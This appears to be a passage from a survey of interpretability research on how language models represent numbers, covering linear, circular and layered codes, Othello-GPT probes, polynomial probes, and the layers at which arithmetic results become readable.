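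Fu and colleagues also tested numbers up to 999,999, which take two or three tokens, using the last token's hidden state in a middle layer. In seven models, κ was at least 97.7 for mod 2, 5 and 10 and at least 88.4 for mod 1000. The last token still contains the last digit, which is all that mod 2, 5 and 10 require, although they describe this as a harder test. When Llama 3 splits 471798 into 471 and 798, the last token also gives the remainder mod 1000. Mod 7 depends on the earlier token as well, and all seven models were at chance on it. But a linear classifier could not read mod 7 from Llama 3 8B's single-token numbers either, so this failure does not show that information about the earlier token is missing. Fu and colleagues' statement that separability extends to mod 10,000 is more relevant, because the remainder of 471798 is then 1798, and its first digit comes from the earlier token.

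## When is a number linearly represented?

Regression can read a number's rough size from a hidden state, circular probes can read its digits, and linear classifiers can read its remainders. All these probes are linear, but they support different claims about how a model stores numbers. "Linearly decodable" only describes what a linear probe can recover. "Linearly represented" is a claim about the model's own code, and researchers use it in three senses:

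- A line: the hidden state moves further in one direction as the number grows.
- A circle or helix: a linear map picks out a few dimensions in which the numbers lie on a curve.
- Separable classes: a linear classifier can tell the digits or remainders apart.

A model could also use a layered code, in which no fixed linear map isolates the quantity but the network can still recover it step by step.

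Whether a number is linearly represented depends on which property of the number a probe reads. If numbers are evenly spaced along a line, a linear regression can read their value, but a linear classifier cannot read their units digit, as the previous section showed. If they lie on a circle with period 10, a linear classifier can read the units digit but not whether it is odd, because odd and even digits alternate around the circle.

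The scale of the label matters too. Suppose a model stored exactly the logarithm of n along one direction, so that the numbers lay in order on a line. A linear regression predicting the logarithm would have an R² of 1, but for the numbers from 1 to 1,000, one predicting n itself would have an R² of only about 0.75, with a typical error of about 144.

### What a successful probe leaves open

Suppose a model gives each of the ten digits its own direction, at right angles to all the others. The digits then lie on neither a line nor a circle, but a regression can still read the digit exactly by giving the direction for digit k a weight of k. A circular probe can read it too, by giving that direction the weights cos(36k°) and sin(36k°). So the success of Levy and Geva's circular probes does not by itself show that Llama 3 arranges digits in a circle.

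Failure rules out more, provided that the probe had enough training data and the hidden states contain little noise.

| Sense | Probe that tests it | What failure rules out | What success leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | linear regression | a line on that label's scale | whether the probe built the line from separate directions |
| Circle or helix | circular or sinusoidal probe | a circle or helix with those periods | whether the probe built the circle from separate directions |
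| Separable classes | linear classifier | all three linear senses, for that label | how the model arranges the classes |
| Layered code | a probe that decodes in steps | a code with those particular steps | whether the model also has a linear code |

To find out how a model arranges its numbers, researchers need evidence that does not come from fitting a probe to the expected shape.

### Circles for weekdays and months

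Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for such evidence in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They define a feature as a function that maps inputs to points in a space of some dimension. For example, a one-dimensional feature could map each integer token to its value, which places the integers on a line. A feature with more dimensions counts as irreducible only if no rotation splits it into simpler parts. Those parts could be statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, as with a separate direction for each breed of dog.

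This definition distinguishes digits arranged on a circle from digits represented by unrelated directions. Real data rarely fit the definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues also measure the largest share of points that some projection puts close to zero, within a tenth of the projection's typical size. If each digit has its own direction, the projection onto the direction for 7 is zero for the other nine digits, which gives a share of 0.9. For ten digits evenly spaced on a circle, the share is at most 0.3 for any projection. The tens and units digits of a two-digit number are independent if all such numbers are equally common, so a code with one circle for the tens digit and another for the units digit would count as two circles rather than one four-dimensional feature.

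Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Covering a circle takes many similar directions, so they grouped the dictionary directions by similarity. In GPT-2, some groups showed days, months and years arranged in circles, and in Mistral 7B they found circles for days and months. The autoencoders were trained without these labels. The researchers picked out the GPT-2 circles by eye, but these also ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups on their measures of irreducibility.

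Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 125 and 31. They trained a circular probe on the hidden state at the day or month, using only the five directions of greatest variance to limit overfitting. They then moved the hidden state to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state did. When they moved the state to points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended on the point's angle.

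The autoencoder's plane also transferred better between layers than the probe's. Engels and colleagues took both planes from layer 8 of Mistral and intervened on them at layer 6. They measured the score of the original answer minus the score of the intended new one, so a negative result means that the intervention worked. The autoencoder's plane gave −2.32 and the probe's gave 0.03. A probe can find a plane that works in its own layer without finding the one that the model uses across layers.

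The results do not show that every circle is used in calculation. GPT-2 has circles for days and months but correctly answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few interpretable features of this kind.

Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama 3.1 8B adds month numbers in base 10, raise a further objection. If the model rotated around a circle of months, it should be just as accurate when a sum goes past December. It answered every question correctly when the sum stayed within the year, but only 55% when the sum went past December. However, 78 of the 144 month questions in the earlier study by Engels and colleagues also go past December, and Llama 3 8B missed at most one of them. The two studies used different models and prompts, and Engels and colleagues counted the highest-scoring month as the answer,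 so the objection may not apply to the models they tested.

Engels and colleagues originally titled their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. The title prompted a discussion in which researchers came to distinguish the claim that features lie in small linear subspaces from the claim that each of these subspaces is a single line. Engels and colleagues now call their circles linear only in the first sense.

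### Black and white in Othello

A code can be nonlinear under one labeling and linear under another. The best-known case comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flipping the opponent's discs that they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on the move sequences of 20 million random games. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but only 0.01% of the model's top predictions for the next move were illegal.

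Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probe was never more than 80% accurate, while an MLP probe reached 98%. They concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form. As a check, they ran the same probes on an untrained network, where the MLP probe was hardly more accurate than the linear one. They also changed hidden states until the MLP probe predicted a different board, and the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the new board.

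In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it was. The table gives the accuracy at each probe's best layer.

| Labels | Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| black, white, empty | linear classifier | 79.6% | 75.0% |
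| black, white, empty | MLP | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| mine, yours, empty | linear classifier | not tested | 99.6% |

To see why the label matters, write c = 1 for a black disc and c = −1 for a white one, and t = 1 when it is black's turn and t = −1 when it is white's. The disc belongs to the current player if m = 1 and to the opponent if m = −1, where

m = c·t, and therefore c = m·t.

A disc is black if m and t are equal and white if they differ. This is an exclusive-or, a rule that depends on whether two yes-or-no facts agree. Suppose the hidden state has one direction for m and another for t. A linear probe computes

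score = w₁m + w₂t + b,

and should give a positive score for black and a negative one for white. The two cases with a black disc are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and their scores add up to 2b. The two cases with a white disc are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and their scores also add up to 2b. Both black scores can't be positive while both white scores are negative, so the probe must get at least one of the four cases wrong. An MLP needs only two hidden neurons, because

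ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t)

is 2 for black and 0 for white.

The linear probe's accuracy of 75–80% is about what we would expect from this explanation. Li and colleagues report that about 53% of the squares were empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the others would be right about 76% of the time (53% + 47%/2), so a probe can reach this accuracy with almost no information about colour.

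The relabelled code also let Nanda and colleagues intervene more simply, by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream. The model's predictions then averaged 0.10 errors per position when checked against the new board, compared with 0.12 for the original method and 2.72 without intervention. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which fits the new labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same kind of linear code even in a one-layer model, and Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found similar board features in seven different language models trained on the game.

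Nanda and colleagues warn that a label that seems natural to people may not be the quantity the model uses. They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. This neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity used in Newton's law.

### A result digit and its carry

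The digits of a sum raise the same problem. Each digit depends on the digits above it and on the carry from the right:

s = (p + carry) mod 10, where p = (a + b) mod 10.

In 47 + 38, the tens column gives p = 7, and the carry raises it to s = 8. Whether s is odd is the exclusive-or of whether p is odd and whether there is a carry. Suppose a hidden state has a separate direction for each value of p and another for the carry, but the model has not yet combined them. If all 20 combinations of p and the carry are equally common, a linear probe can classify s as odd or even correctly in at most 75% of cases.

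Reading the digit itself is easier. Let gₖ be the amount that a carry adds to the classifier's score for digit k. When the column value is 4, digit 4 must score highest without a carry and digit 5 must score highest with one, so g₅ > g₄. The same reasoning for column values 0 through 8 gives g₀ < g₁ < … < g₉. But a 9 with a carry becomes a 0, which requires g₀ > g₉, a contradiction. A linear classifier can satisfy all but one of these conditions, so it can get 19 of the 20 combinations of column value and carry right.

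The hundreds digits in Sun and colleagues' sums never wrap around to 0, so even this exception does not apply. A linear classifier could therefore read the hundreds digit perfectly from a hidden state that contained the column value and the carry separately. The classifier's success does not show that Gemma had already combined them, except at the last layer, where the finished digit must be present for the unembedding. A probe for whether the digit is odd or even would be a stricter test, because accuracy well above 75% would require the hidden state to contain more than the separate column value and carry.

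### Digits stored by size

In both of these examples, the quantities that determine the label are represented linearly even when the label is not. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes a code that is not linear even after the label is changed. Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and update a single hidden vector. The GRUs had to read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them, so the hidden vector had to contain the whole sequence when the input ended. Networks with 48 to 1,024 coordinates in that vector all repeated at least 95% of sequences exactly.

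To test for a linear code, Csordás and colleagues looked for a separate subspace for each position in the sequence. They replaced the contents of selected subspaces with those from another sequence and checked whether the output changed in exactly the selected positions. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. For a third kind of edit, they assumed that a symbol's vector has the same direction wherever the symbol appears and that position sets only the vector's magnitude.

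| Coordinates | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Edit by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The two smallest networks appear to use only the code based on size, which Csordás and colleagues call an onion representation. A number in such a code would look roughly like this:

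h(47) = E(4) + 0.1·E(7),

where E(k) is the vector for digit k. The first digit dominates, so the network can read it off directly. After outputting 4, the network takes that 4 as its next input and removes E(4) from its hidden vector, which leaves the 7.

No linear probe can read the second digit from this code, whatever the vectors E are. Suppose a probe scores numbers ending in 7 higher than numbers ending in 4. Then 77 scores higher than 44, so E(7) must raise the score more than E(4) does. But 47 must also score higher than 74. Because the first digit counts ten times as much as the second, this requires E(4) to raise the score more than E(7) does, which is a contradiction.

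The ordinary number line is a special case in which E(k) is k times a fixed vector, so h(47) is 4.7 times that vector. The number's value lies on a line, but its later digits are in a layered code. This is another reason to say which property of the number a claim is about.

Csordás and colleagues also trained probes on the 64-coordinate networks. A linear probe and an MLP that decoded the whole sequence at once both failed, while a probe that decoded and removed one symbol at a time was about 98% accurate. So a quantity can be present even when both of the usual probes fail to find it. They call decoding in one pass impossible, but their result applies only to probes of the size they trained, because a large enough MLP could imitate the symbol-by-symbol steps.

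The size-based edit also worked on large networks that have a separate subspace for each position, so a successful edit does not prove that a network uses only the code the edit is based on.

Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, so it is unclear how much of this applies to them. The small GRUs had to distinguish 270 combinations of symbol and position with only 48 or 64 coordinates. A three-digit number needs 30 combinations of digit and place, and Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 coordinates. Csordás and colleagues point out that language models also have to fit a huge number of other features into the residual stream, so they may still need to save space. But the code they found in the GRUs suits a sequence that the network reads back in order, and they doubt that it could serve as general storage.

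### Does the architecture require linear codes?

Saurez and colleagues argue that linear probes work on transformers because of how transformers are built. Their argument assumes that layers add their outputs to the residual stream, that the model uses the same weights in every context, and that information passes through linear maps. These maps are the unembedding and the part of attention that copies information from one position to another. They call a feature f communicable if it appears in more than one context and some fixed weighted sum recovers it:

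w·h = g(f) in every context,

where g assigns a number to each value of the feature. They prove that the information about such a feature lies in a subspace that stays the same in all contexts.

The definition already requires a fixed weighted sum that recovers the feature, so the theorem cannot explain why a feature is linearly decodable. The definition is also stricter than the model's task requires. To output a 7, the model only has to give the token "7" the highest score. That score can be 12 in one context and 20 in another, whereas the definition requires the weighted sum to be the same every time.

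The informal argument is more useful than the theorem. If the next step in a model can only take weighted sums, the information it needs must already be in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This is why a linear classifier can read the finished digit at the last layer. MLP layers don't need their inputs in that form, since they can combine a column value with a carry, or a disc's owner with the player's turn. Saurez and colleagues' division experiment, which replaced the unembedding with an MLP, supports this.

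The theory also doesn't establish which of the three linear senses applies. Saurez and colleagues show that a feature with K values needs at most K − 1 dimensions, or nine for a digit. They claim in their proof that separable classes must use all K − 1 dimensions, but ten digits on a circle are separable in two. They acknowledge that they cannot say when a subspace reduces to a single direction. They also exclude features that act through nonlinear gating, such as the part of attention that determines which positions to read from. Apart from the division experiment, their tests use categories such as animals, countries and emotions, and none of them involves numbers in a language model.

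### Which nonlinear probes are principled?

A researcher may want a nonlinear probe because a transformer's MLP layers can use nonlinear combinations. But a powerful enough probe can compute almost anything, so its power needs a limit. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, derive one from a symmetry. Suppose two models give every token the same score on every input. If their final hidden states fill all the available dimensions and their unembedding matrices have full rank, then an invertible linear map turns one model's states into the other's. If the unembedding also has constant terms, the map can include a shift. A probe's findings should not depend on which of the two models a researcher studies, so the family of probes should stay the same under any such change of coordinates.

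Lee and Kondor add a second condition to keep the probes simple. The probes must form a finite-dimensional linear space, so the sum of two probes, or a multiple of one, is also in the family. They prove that the only families of scoring functions that meet both conditions are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes have degree 1, and quadratic probes, which can also multiply pairs of coordinates, have degree 2.

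An MLP probe meets the symmetry condition, since a change of coordinates only changes its first layer of weights. It fails the second condition because the sum of two probes with 512 hidden neurons generally needs 1,024. The theorem therefore excludes MLP probes because of how it defines simplicity, and a researcher who defines it differently could keep them. The theorem applies to what a family of probes can express, not to how researchers train them. A ridge penalty, for example, makes the fit depend on the coordinates.

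The colour of an Othello disc, c = m·t, is a product of two features, so a probe needs exactly degree 2 to read it. Lee and Kondor tested the same kind of rule on artificial data. They encoded two values, each 1 or −1, in a 64-dimensional space and trained probes to tell whether the values were equal. A linear probe was right 50.1% of the time, and a quadratic probe was right 100% of the time.

Some properties of numbers need a much higher degree. For a digit k on a period-10 circle, the function

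cos(5·36k°) = (−1)ᵏ

tells odd from even, and it is a polynomial of degree 5 in the two coordinates of the circle. No lower degree is enough, because a polynomial of degree 4 changes sign at most eight times around a circle and this task needs ten changes. Lee and Kondor found the same pattern in a test they call circular N-parity. For every N from 2 to 8, probes of degree N − 1 were at chance, while probes of degree N were at least 98.5% accurate. If the model also has a period-2 wave, a linear probe is enough.

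Full quadratic probes are expensive. With Gemma's 2,304 coordinates, each class would need about 2.7 million weights. Lee and Kondor therefore recommend probes that multiply only a few pairs of weighted sums, the simplest being

score = (v₁·h + b₁)(v₂·h + b₂) + a linear probe.

They tested this probe on whether a subject and a verb agree in number, using the outputs of linear probes as its input. In three small Pythia models, it ranked a random matching pair above a random mismatched one 90–96% of the time, compared with 73–76% for a linear probe. A full quadratic probe reached only 82–87% because it overfitted.

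The symmetry proof covers only the final hidden state. Lee and Kondor note that middle layers may have different symmetries, which would allow other families of probes. A probe that meets their conditions may also read a label that the model doesn't itself represent. For example, a quadratic probe can read "black" from a hidden state that contains only the disc's owner and whose turn it is by multiplying the two, even if the model never does.

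## At which layer does the result become readable, and for which operations?

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a result that no probe can read at layer 10 may be easy to read at layer 20. In Gemma, three of Sun and colleagues' probes improved with depth and levelled off in the last four or five of 26 layers, while linear regression did badly throughout. Those measurements cover one digit of one operation, but other researchers have traced the intermediate steps of a sum and the results of all four basic operations.

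Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, followed additions through the 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The prompts had the form "Calculate: 66+75 = ", and Yan took the hidden state at the final space, where the model predicts its answer. The model outputs a three-digit sum as a single token, so all its digits must be ready at that position by the last layer. Yan trained a separate linear classifier at every layer for each of these labels:

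| Label | Examples | Accuracy rises | Accuracy peaks or levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of problem: a + b, b + a or a + a, where a > b | about 10,000 | in the early layers | about layer 10 |
| Whether a given column produces a carry | 1,000 per column | from about layer 14 | about layer 19 |
| Exact sum, out of ten consecutive values | 4,000 per group | from about layer 8, steeply from 16 | about layer 19 |
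| Units, tens or hundreds digit of the sum | 1,000 | in the middle layers | about layer 28 |

Most of these probes peaked at 95% or higher. Yan concludes that the model works in four stages, encoding first the structure of the problem, then the sums and carries, then the digits of the result, and finally the output token.

The evidence for a separate digit stage is weak. In the exact-sum experiment, the ten classes in a group were consecutive values such as 500 to 509. They differ only in their units digit, so a probe that reads the units digit solves the task. The units digit was therefore readable at layer 19 in that experiment, but only at about layer 28 in the other. The exact-sum probe was trained on 3,200 examples and the other probe on 800, both using hidden states with 4,096 coordinates. The exact-sum probe also had an easier task because the rest of the sum never changed within a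 group. Training both probes on equally large and varied sets would show whether the digits become readable later than the sum.

Carries became slightly harder to read after layer 19 or 20. Yan suggests that later layers add information that partly obscures them. In Qwen3-4B, however, Wen and colleagues could still read the carry from the final hidden state. They could also read the last digit of the column's sum before the carry in 98.6% of cases.

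Yan also tested whether a probe for the hundreds digit of sums works on other operations. It reached about 90% on subtraction and 80% on multiplication. We should expect some transfer in the last layers, because the unembedding has only one set of weights for the token "376", whichever operation produced it. Transfer in the middle layers would be better evidence that the operations share a code.

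### Reading a middle layer with the final unembedding

Yan compared the trained probes with the logit lens, which applies the model's own unembedding to an earlier hidden state as if it came from the last layer. The logit lens is therefore also a linear classifier, but its weights are fixed and not fitted to the layer being read. On 1,000 three-digit sums, the correct token first reached the top rank between layers 23 and 32, most often at layer 29. It had done so for about half of the sums by layer 28, nine layers after a trained classifier could read the units digit.

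The logit lens faces a harder test than the trained classifier because it has to pick the right token from the whole vocabulary rather than choose among ten values. It can also read a result only if the model has already placed it in the directions that the unembedding uses, whereas a trained probe can find it in other directions.

This difference affects conclusions about how models add. Zhou and colleagues, who relied on the unembedding, described a model that gradually refines its prediction from layer to layer. Štefánik and colleagues instead trained probes on the correct result and could read sums precisely at earlier layers than that account suggests. They conclude that their finding conflicts with gradual refinement and supports the view that the model combines the operands in one or a few late layers.

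Both findings could be right, because a model could form a sum within a few layers and then take many more to move it into the output directions. Štefánik and colleagues also describe gradual refinement in their appendix, where the average distance between the probe's answer and the correct one tends to shrink with depth for all four operations.

A probe's mean error cannot show whether the model refines each result step by step. Suppose that at some layer a probe reads half of the results exactly and guesses at random on the others. Two random numbers from 0 to 999 differ by about 333 on average, so the mean error is about 167. A probe that misses every result by 167 has the same mean error, but only this second pattern would suggest step-by-step refinement. To distinguish the two patterns, researchers would need to track the errors on individual problems through the layers.

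### Sums, differences, products and quotients

In these output experiments, Štefánik and colleagues gave the models prompts of the form "The result of x₁ × x₂ is" and trained probes for each operation at every layer. They compared linear probes from earlier work, including regression on the logarithm, with the sinusoidal probe and their own parametric version. The parametric probe matched or outperformed the others, reading sums with close to 100% accuracy and products with a little over 80%. In the final hidden states of Llama 3 1B, the waves were more regular for sums than for products.

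They then checked how often the probe of at least one layer found the correct result, both when the model itself had answered correctly and when it had not. The figures appear to come from Llama 3.2 3B. Each value in the second row below is 100% minus the reported share of results that no probe found.

| | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 99.8% | 90.4% | 5.9% |
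| Probe finds the result when the model is right | 98.6% | 99.97% | 73.9% | 94.1% |
| Probe finds the result when the model is wrong | – | 56.8% | 26.3% | 94.4% |

The table is captioned as probe accuracy, but its first row must be the model's own accuracy. Addition has no entry for wrong answers, which is what we would expect if the model made no errors. Štefánik and colleagues also report that removing one layer from the model raised its multiplication accuracy from 90.38% to 92.91%. The 5.9% for division is therefore how often the model gave the right quotient, not how often a probe could read it.

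For multiplication, some errors clearly come from the probe, which missed 26.1% of the products that the model got right. The probe covers only numbers up to 999, which are single tokens in this model, so the unembedding decoded each of these products correctly from the last hidden state. Training did not give the probe weights that could do the same.

When the model's answer was wrong, the probe found the correct product much less often, in 26.3% of cases. If the probe misses about a quarter of the products that are present, regardless of whether the model answers correctly, then the model had formed the correct product in perhaps a third of its errors. In the rest, there was probably no finished product to read. The corresponding figure for subtraction, 56.8%, is less reliable because the model got only 0.2% of the subtractions wrong.

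### Did the model form the quotients?

For division, by contrast, a probe found the quotient about 94% of the time, whether the model's answer was right or wrong. The model may usually form the quotient but fail to output it when it answers incorrectly. This pattern could arise if the model starts its answer with a word or a decimal instead of the expected whole number.

An intervention supports this explanation. Removing a single layer reduced the model's division errors by 27% to 64%, depending on the layer, which would raise its accuracy from 5.9% to between 31% and 66%. Removing a layer is unlikely to give a model the ability to divide, so many of the quotients were probably already available.

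But 94% is probably too high. The probe gets credit if it yields the right answer at any of Llama 3.2 3B's 28 layers, so it has many chances to be right by luck. Quotients are also easy to guess. Among all exact divisions of a number from 1 to 999, the quotient is 1 in 14% of cases and at most 10 in 41%. If Štefánik and colleagues' problems were similar, probes that captured only rough information about the operands could often have produced the right quotient at some layer. The accuracy of the best single layer, compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common quotient, would give a better estimate.

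The low division score is therefore weak evidence against the probe. It measures the model's output, and the model had computed the quotient internally for at least some of the problems it answered incorrectly.

### Products from rough size to exact value

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, looked more closely at how a product develops. They had Gemma4-12B-it, a 48-layer model that accepts text and images, multiply each number from 0 to 99 by each number from 0 to 9. Of these 1,000 problems, they kept those the model answered correctly. They read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

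In the middle layers, a linear classifier was poor at identifying the exact product but often ranked it among its top few candidates. At the same layers, a probe could predict the sine and cosine of a wave long enough to span the whole range of products, which gives a product's approximate size. Accuracy on the exact product rose sharply around layer 35. Juan and colleagues conclude that the model starts from a rough estimate and refines it into an exact product.

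The early estimate may not be the model's own, because the operands alone reveal much of a product's size. Over all 1,000 problems, the best formula of the form

ŷ = 4.5a + 49.5b − 222.75

accounts for 84% of the variance in a × b. A linear probe could compute this from a hidden state that contains a and b separately, even if the model had not yet multiplied them.

The exact classifier also had few examples to learn from. The problems with no zero in them have only about 450 different products, so each product comes up about twice on average. Another 109 problems have the answer 0, presumably one reason Juan and colleagues used a subset with more evenly distributed results. A classifier that learns a separate weight vector for each product may need a very clean signal to succeed, while a probe for a single long wave can learn from every problem. Some of the delay between the rough and the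 exact reading could therefore come from the probes. But the data and the probes were the same at every layer, so the sharp rise around layer 35 must reflect a change in the hidden states.

The results of addition and subtraction also became much easier to read around layer 35. At layer 34, the plane for period 10 barely separated results by their units digit. A circle began to form at layer 35 and was clear by layer 38. A probe trained on sums worked well on differences, and vice versa. So this model reaches an exact result for all three operations at about the same depth.

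Juan and colleagues also probed two intermediate quantities in multiplication. For 47 × 8, the units column gives 7 × 8 = 56, so the product ends in 6 and 5 carries over. The tens column gives 4 × 8 + 5 = 37, so the product is 10 × 37 + 6 = 376. They found that the 56 and the product share planes for periods 2, 5 and 10, while the 37's planes for these periods match the product's planes for periods 20, 50 and 100.

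This overlap is weak evidence for separate intermediate steps. 56 and 376 have the same units digit, as such a pair always does, so a probe for period 2, 5 or 10 has the same labels for both. Similarly, 37 is 376 without its last digit. The carry of 5 would be a better target, since the finished product does not show it directly. Interventions do suggest that the two quantities have different roles. The effect of the first peaks near layer 36, while that of the second is weaker but lasts through the later layers.

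### The whole number before its first digit

Gemma 4 outputs one digit per token, so at the end of the prompt it needs only the first digit of its answer. Juan and colleagues nevertheless found the full answer at that position. Interventions had shown that 22 directions at layer 43 control the answer. The researchers separated out the nine most closely tied to the choice of the next digit, and the remaining 13 have no direct effect on the scores of the digit tokens.

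They used only these 13 directions to compare numbers across four conditions: addition and subtraction, each presented as text or as an image. They fitted a rotation and rescaling to map one condition onto another, then tested it on numbers left out of the fit. The nearest of 20 candidates was the correct number 75.5% of the time, compared with 5% by chance and 38.3% for 13 random directions that also avoid the digit scores.

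The results in this test went up to 99, so the 13 directions must contain information about the units digit before the model has output the tens digit. This makes it less likely that models with one token per digit put off computing the later digits until they have output the earlier ones. Gemma 2 2B, where linear regression failed, is a much smaller and older model and may work that way.

### A running total in four-digit products

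In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers. With ordinary training, a model got fewer than 1% of the products entirely right. Bai and colleagues trained another model on problems with worked-out steps, removing more of the steps in each round of training until only the problem and the answer remained. This model got 100% right.

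Both models write the answer from the units digit upwards. At each digit, the key quantity is a running total: the sum of all the digit products in that column plus the carry from the previous one. For 12 × 34, the running totals are

2 × 4 = 8, 

1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, 

1 × 3 + 1 = 4.

The last digits of the running totals, read from the last total to the first, give 408. Each running total determines the current digit and the next carry.

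Bai and colleagues trained linear regression probes to predict this total in the second layer, after attention but before the MLP. For the middle digits, which are the hardest, the average error was much smaller in the successful model than in the one trained the ordinary way.

The study did not probe for individual digit products such as 2 × 4. Its evidence for them comes from attention patterns. In the first layer of the successful model, each attention head reads one digit from each number, and the model stores the combined information at earlier positions. The second layer retrieves it when needed. A probe applied only at the position where the model produces the answer could therefore miss these products in the first layer, even though the model has already prepared them elsewhere.

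At the end of the second layer, the successful model represents the ten output digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism along the three directions of greatest variance. The even digits are on one pentagonal face and the odd digits are on the other. A linear classifier can separate all ten corners. But if the hidden state contained only an evenly shaped prism, linear regression on the digit would reach an R² of 0.21, compared with 0.63 for ten digits on a circle.

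Within a single layer, the model goes from representing a quantity that regression can read to representing one that suits a classifier. This change fits the task because a carry depends on the size of the running total, while the output digit depends only on the total's remainder mod 10.

In a further test, Bai and colleagues trained a new model in the ordinary way but added a penalty whenever a linear regression on its second-layer attention outputs failed to predict the running total. The model learned to multiply with 99% accuracy. Having a running total that linear regression can recover is evidently useful for learning this task, although other arrangements might also work.

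### How depth and operation change the gap

The best probe can depend on the layer. In Gemma 4's middle layers, a probe for rough size succeeded on products while an exact classifier mostly failed, though the classifier caught up in later layers. In the last layers of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found that classifiers read the hundreds digit but regression did not. Testing the probes at only one layer could therefore make either type look better.

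The layer also depends on the operation, but this effect is hard to separate from the effects of the results' size and frequency. In LLaMA 3.1-8B, Chowdhury and colleagues found that regression could read the difference between two numbers in a sequence within the first 16 layers. In a closely related model, Yan's probes could not read sums reliably until about layer 19. However, the differences between the numbers were mostly single-digit, which makes them easier to predict than a three-digit sum.

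Products raise a similar problem. If every ordered pair of factors is equally common, 997 can come only from 1 × 997 and 997 × 1, while 720 can come from 30 pairs. A probe therefore gets far fewer examples of some products than of others, whereas every three-digit difference or sum can come from many pairs. Juan and colleagues avoided much of this problem for addition and subtraction by comparing problems with the same result, such as 17 + 35 and 91 − 39. Adding 4 × 13 to that comparison would show whether 52 is harder to read with a probe when the model multiplies.

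## Could the probe be doing the arithmetic itself?

A probe can predict the correct digit from a hidden state even when Gemma outputs a wrong one. Gemma may have computed the correct digit and then failed to output it, or the hidden state may contain little more than the two operands and the probe may have learned to add them. The second explanation is always possible in arithmetic, because the prompt determines the answer. How serious this problem is depends on what a probe can compute from the operands and how easily it can learn to.

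### What a probe can compute from the operands

Suppose that attention has copied both operands to the equals sign, and that two weighted sums recover them:

u·h = a and v·h = b.

Adding the weights gives

(u + v)·h = a + b.

A linear regression probe with these weights outputs 798 for 327 + 471, although no layer of the model has added the two numbers. The probe can also do this when the model encodes each operand's digits in separate directions rather than the whole number along a line, because a weighted sum of the digits can still give the total.

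Linear regression cannot do the same for a product. Raising a by 1 raises a × b by b, which varies from problem to problem, whereas a weighted sum always changes by the same amount. But a product is also a difference of two squares,

ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4,

and one layer of ReLU neurons can compute squares. For any whole number s from 0 upwards,

s² = ReLU(s) + 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) + …

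For s = 3, this gives 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. With this method, an MLP probe needs 36 hidden neurons to multiply any two digits exactly, and 396 to multiply any two numbers up to 99. The MLP probe that Sun and colleagues used has 512, so it is large enough to do this multiplication itself, although training may not find the right weights.

A linear probe trained to predict the logarithm of a result can multiply and divide if the hidden state contains log a and log b along two directions. It can add them to get log(ab) or subtract them to get log(a/b). One of the probes that Štefánik and colleagues compared on all four operations was a regression on the logarithm, which could read products and quotients that the model never computed.

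The leading digit of a sum is just as easy for a linear classifier. On a line, the totals from 700 to 799 form one unbroken stretch, and the scores

score(k) = k(a + b + 0.5)/100 − k(k + 1)/2

are highest for the correct hundreds digit k. For 798, digit 7 scores 27.90 and digit 8 scores 27.88. The margin is small because 798 is close to 800, but most totals are further from a boundary. If the probe can recover each operand with a typical error of 7, the total has a typical error of about 10, and the hundreds digit is right about 92% of the time.

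The circular probe is less able to use this shortcut. Its ten classes are wedges that meet at a point, and a straight line can cross at most six of them. If the probe only projected the total onto a line, it would miss at least two of the eight hundreds digits in Sun and colleagues' data.

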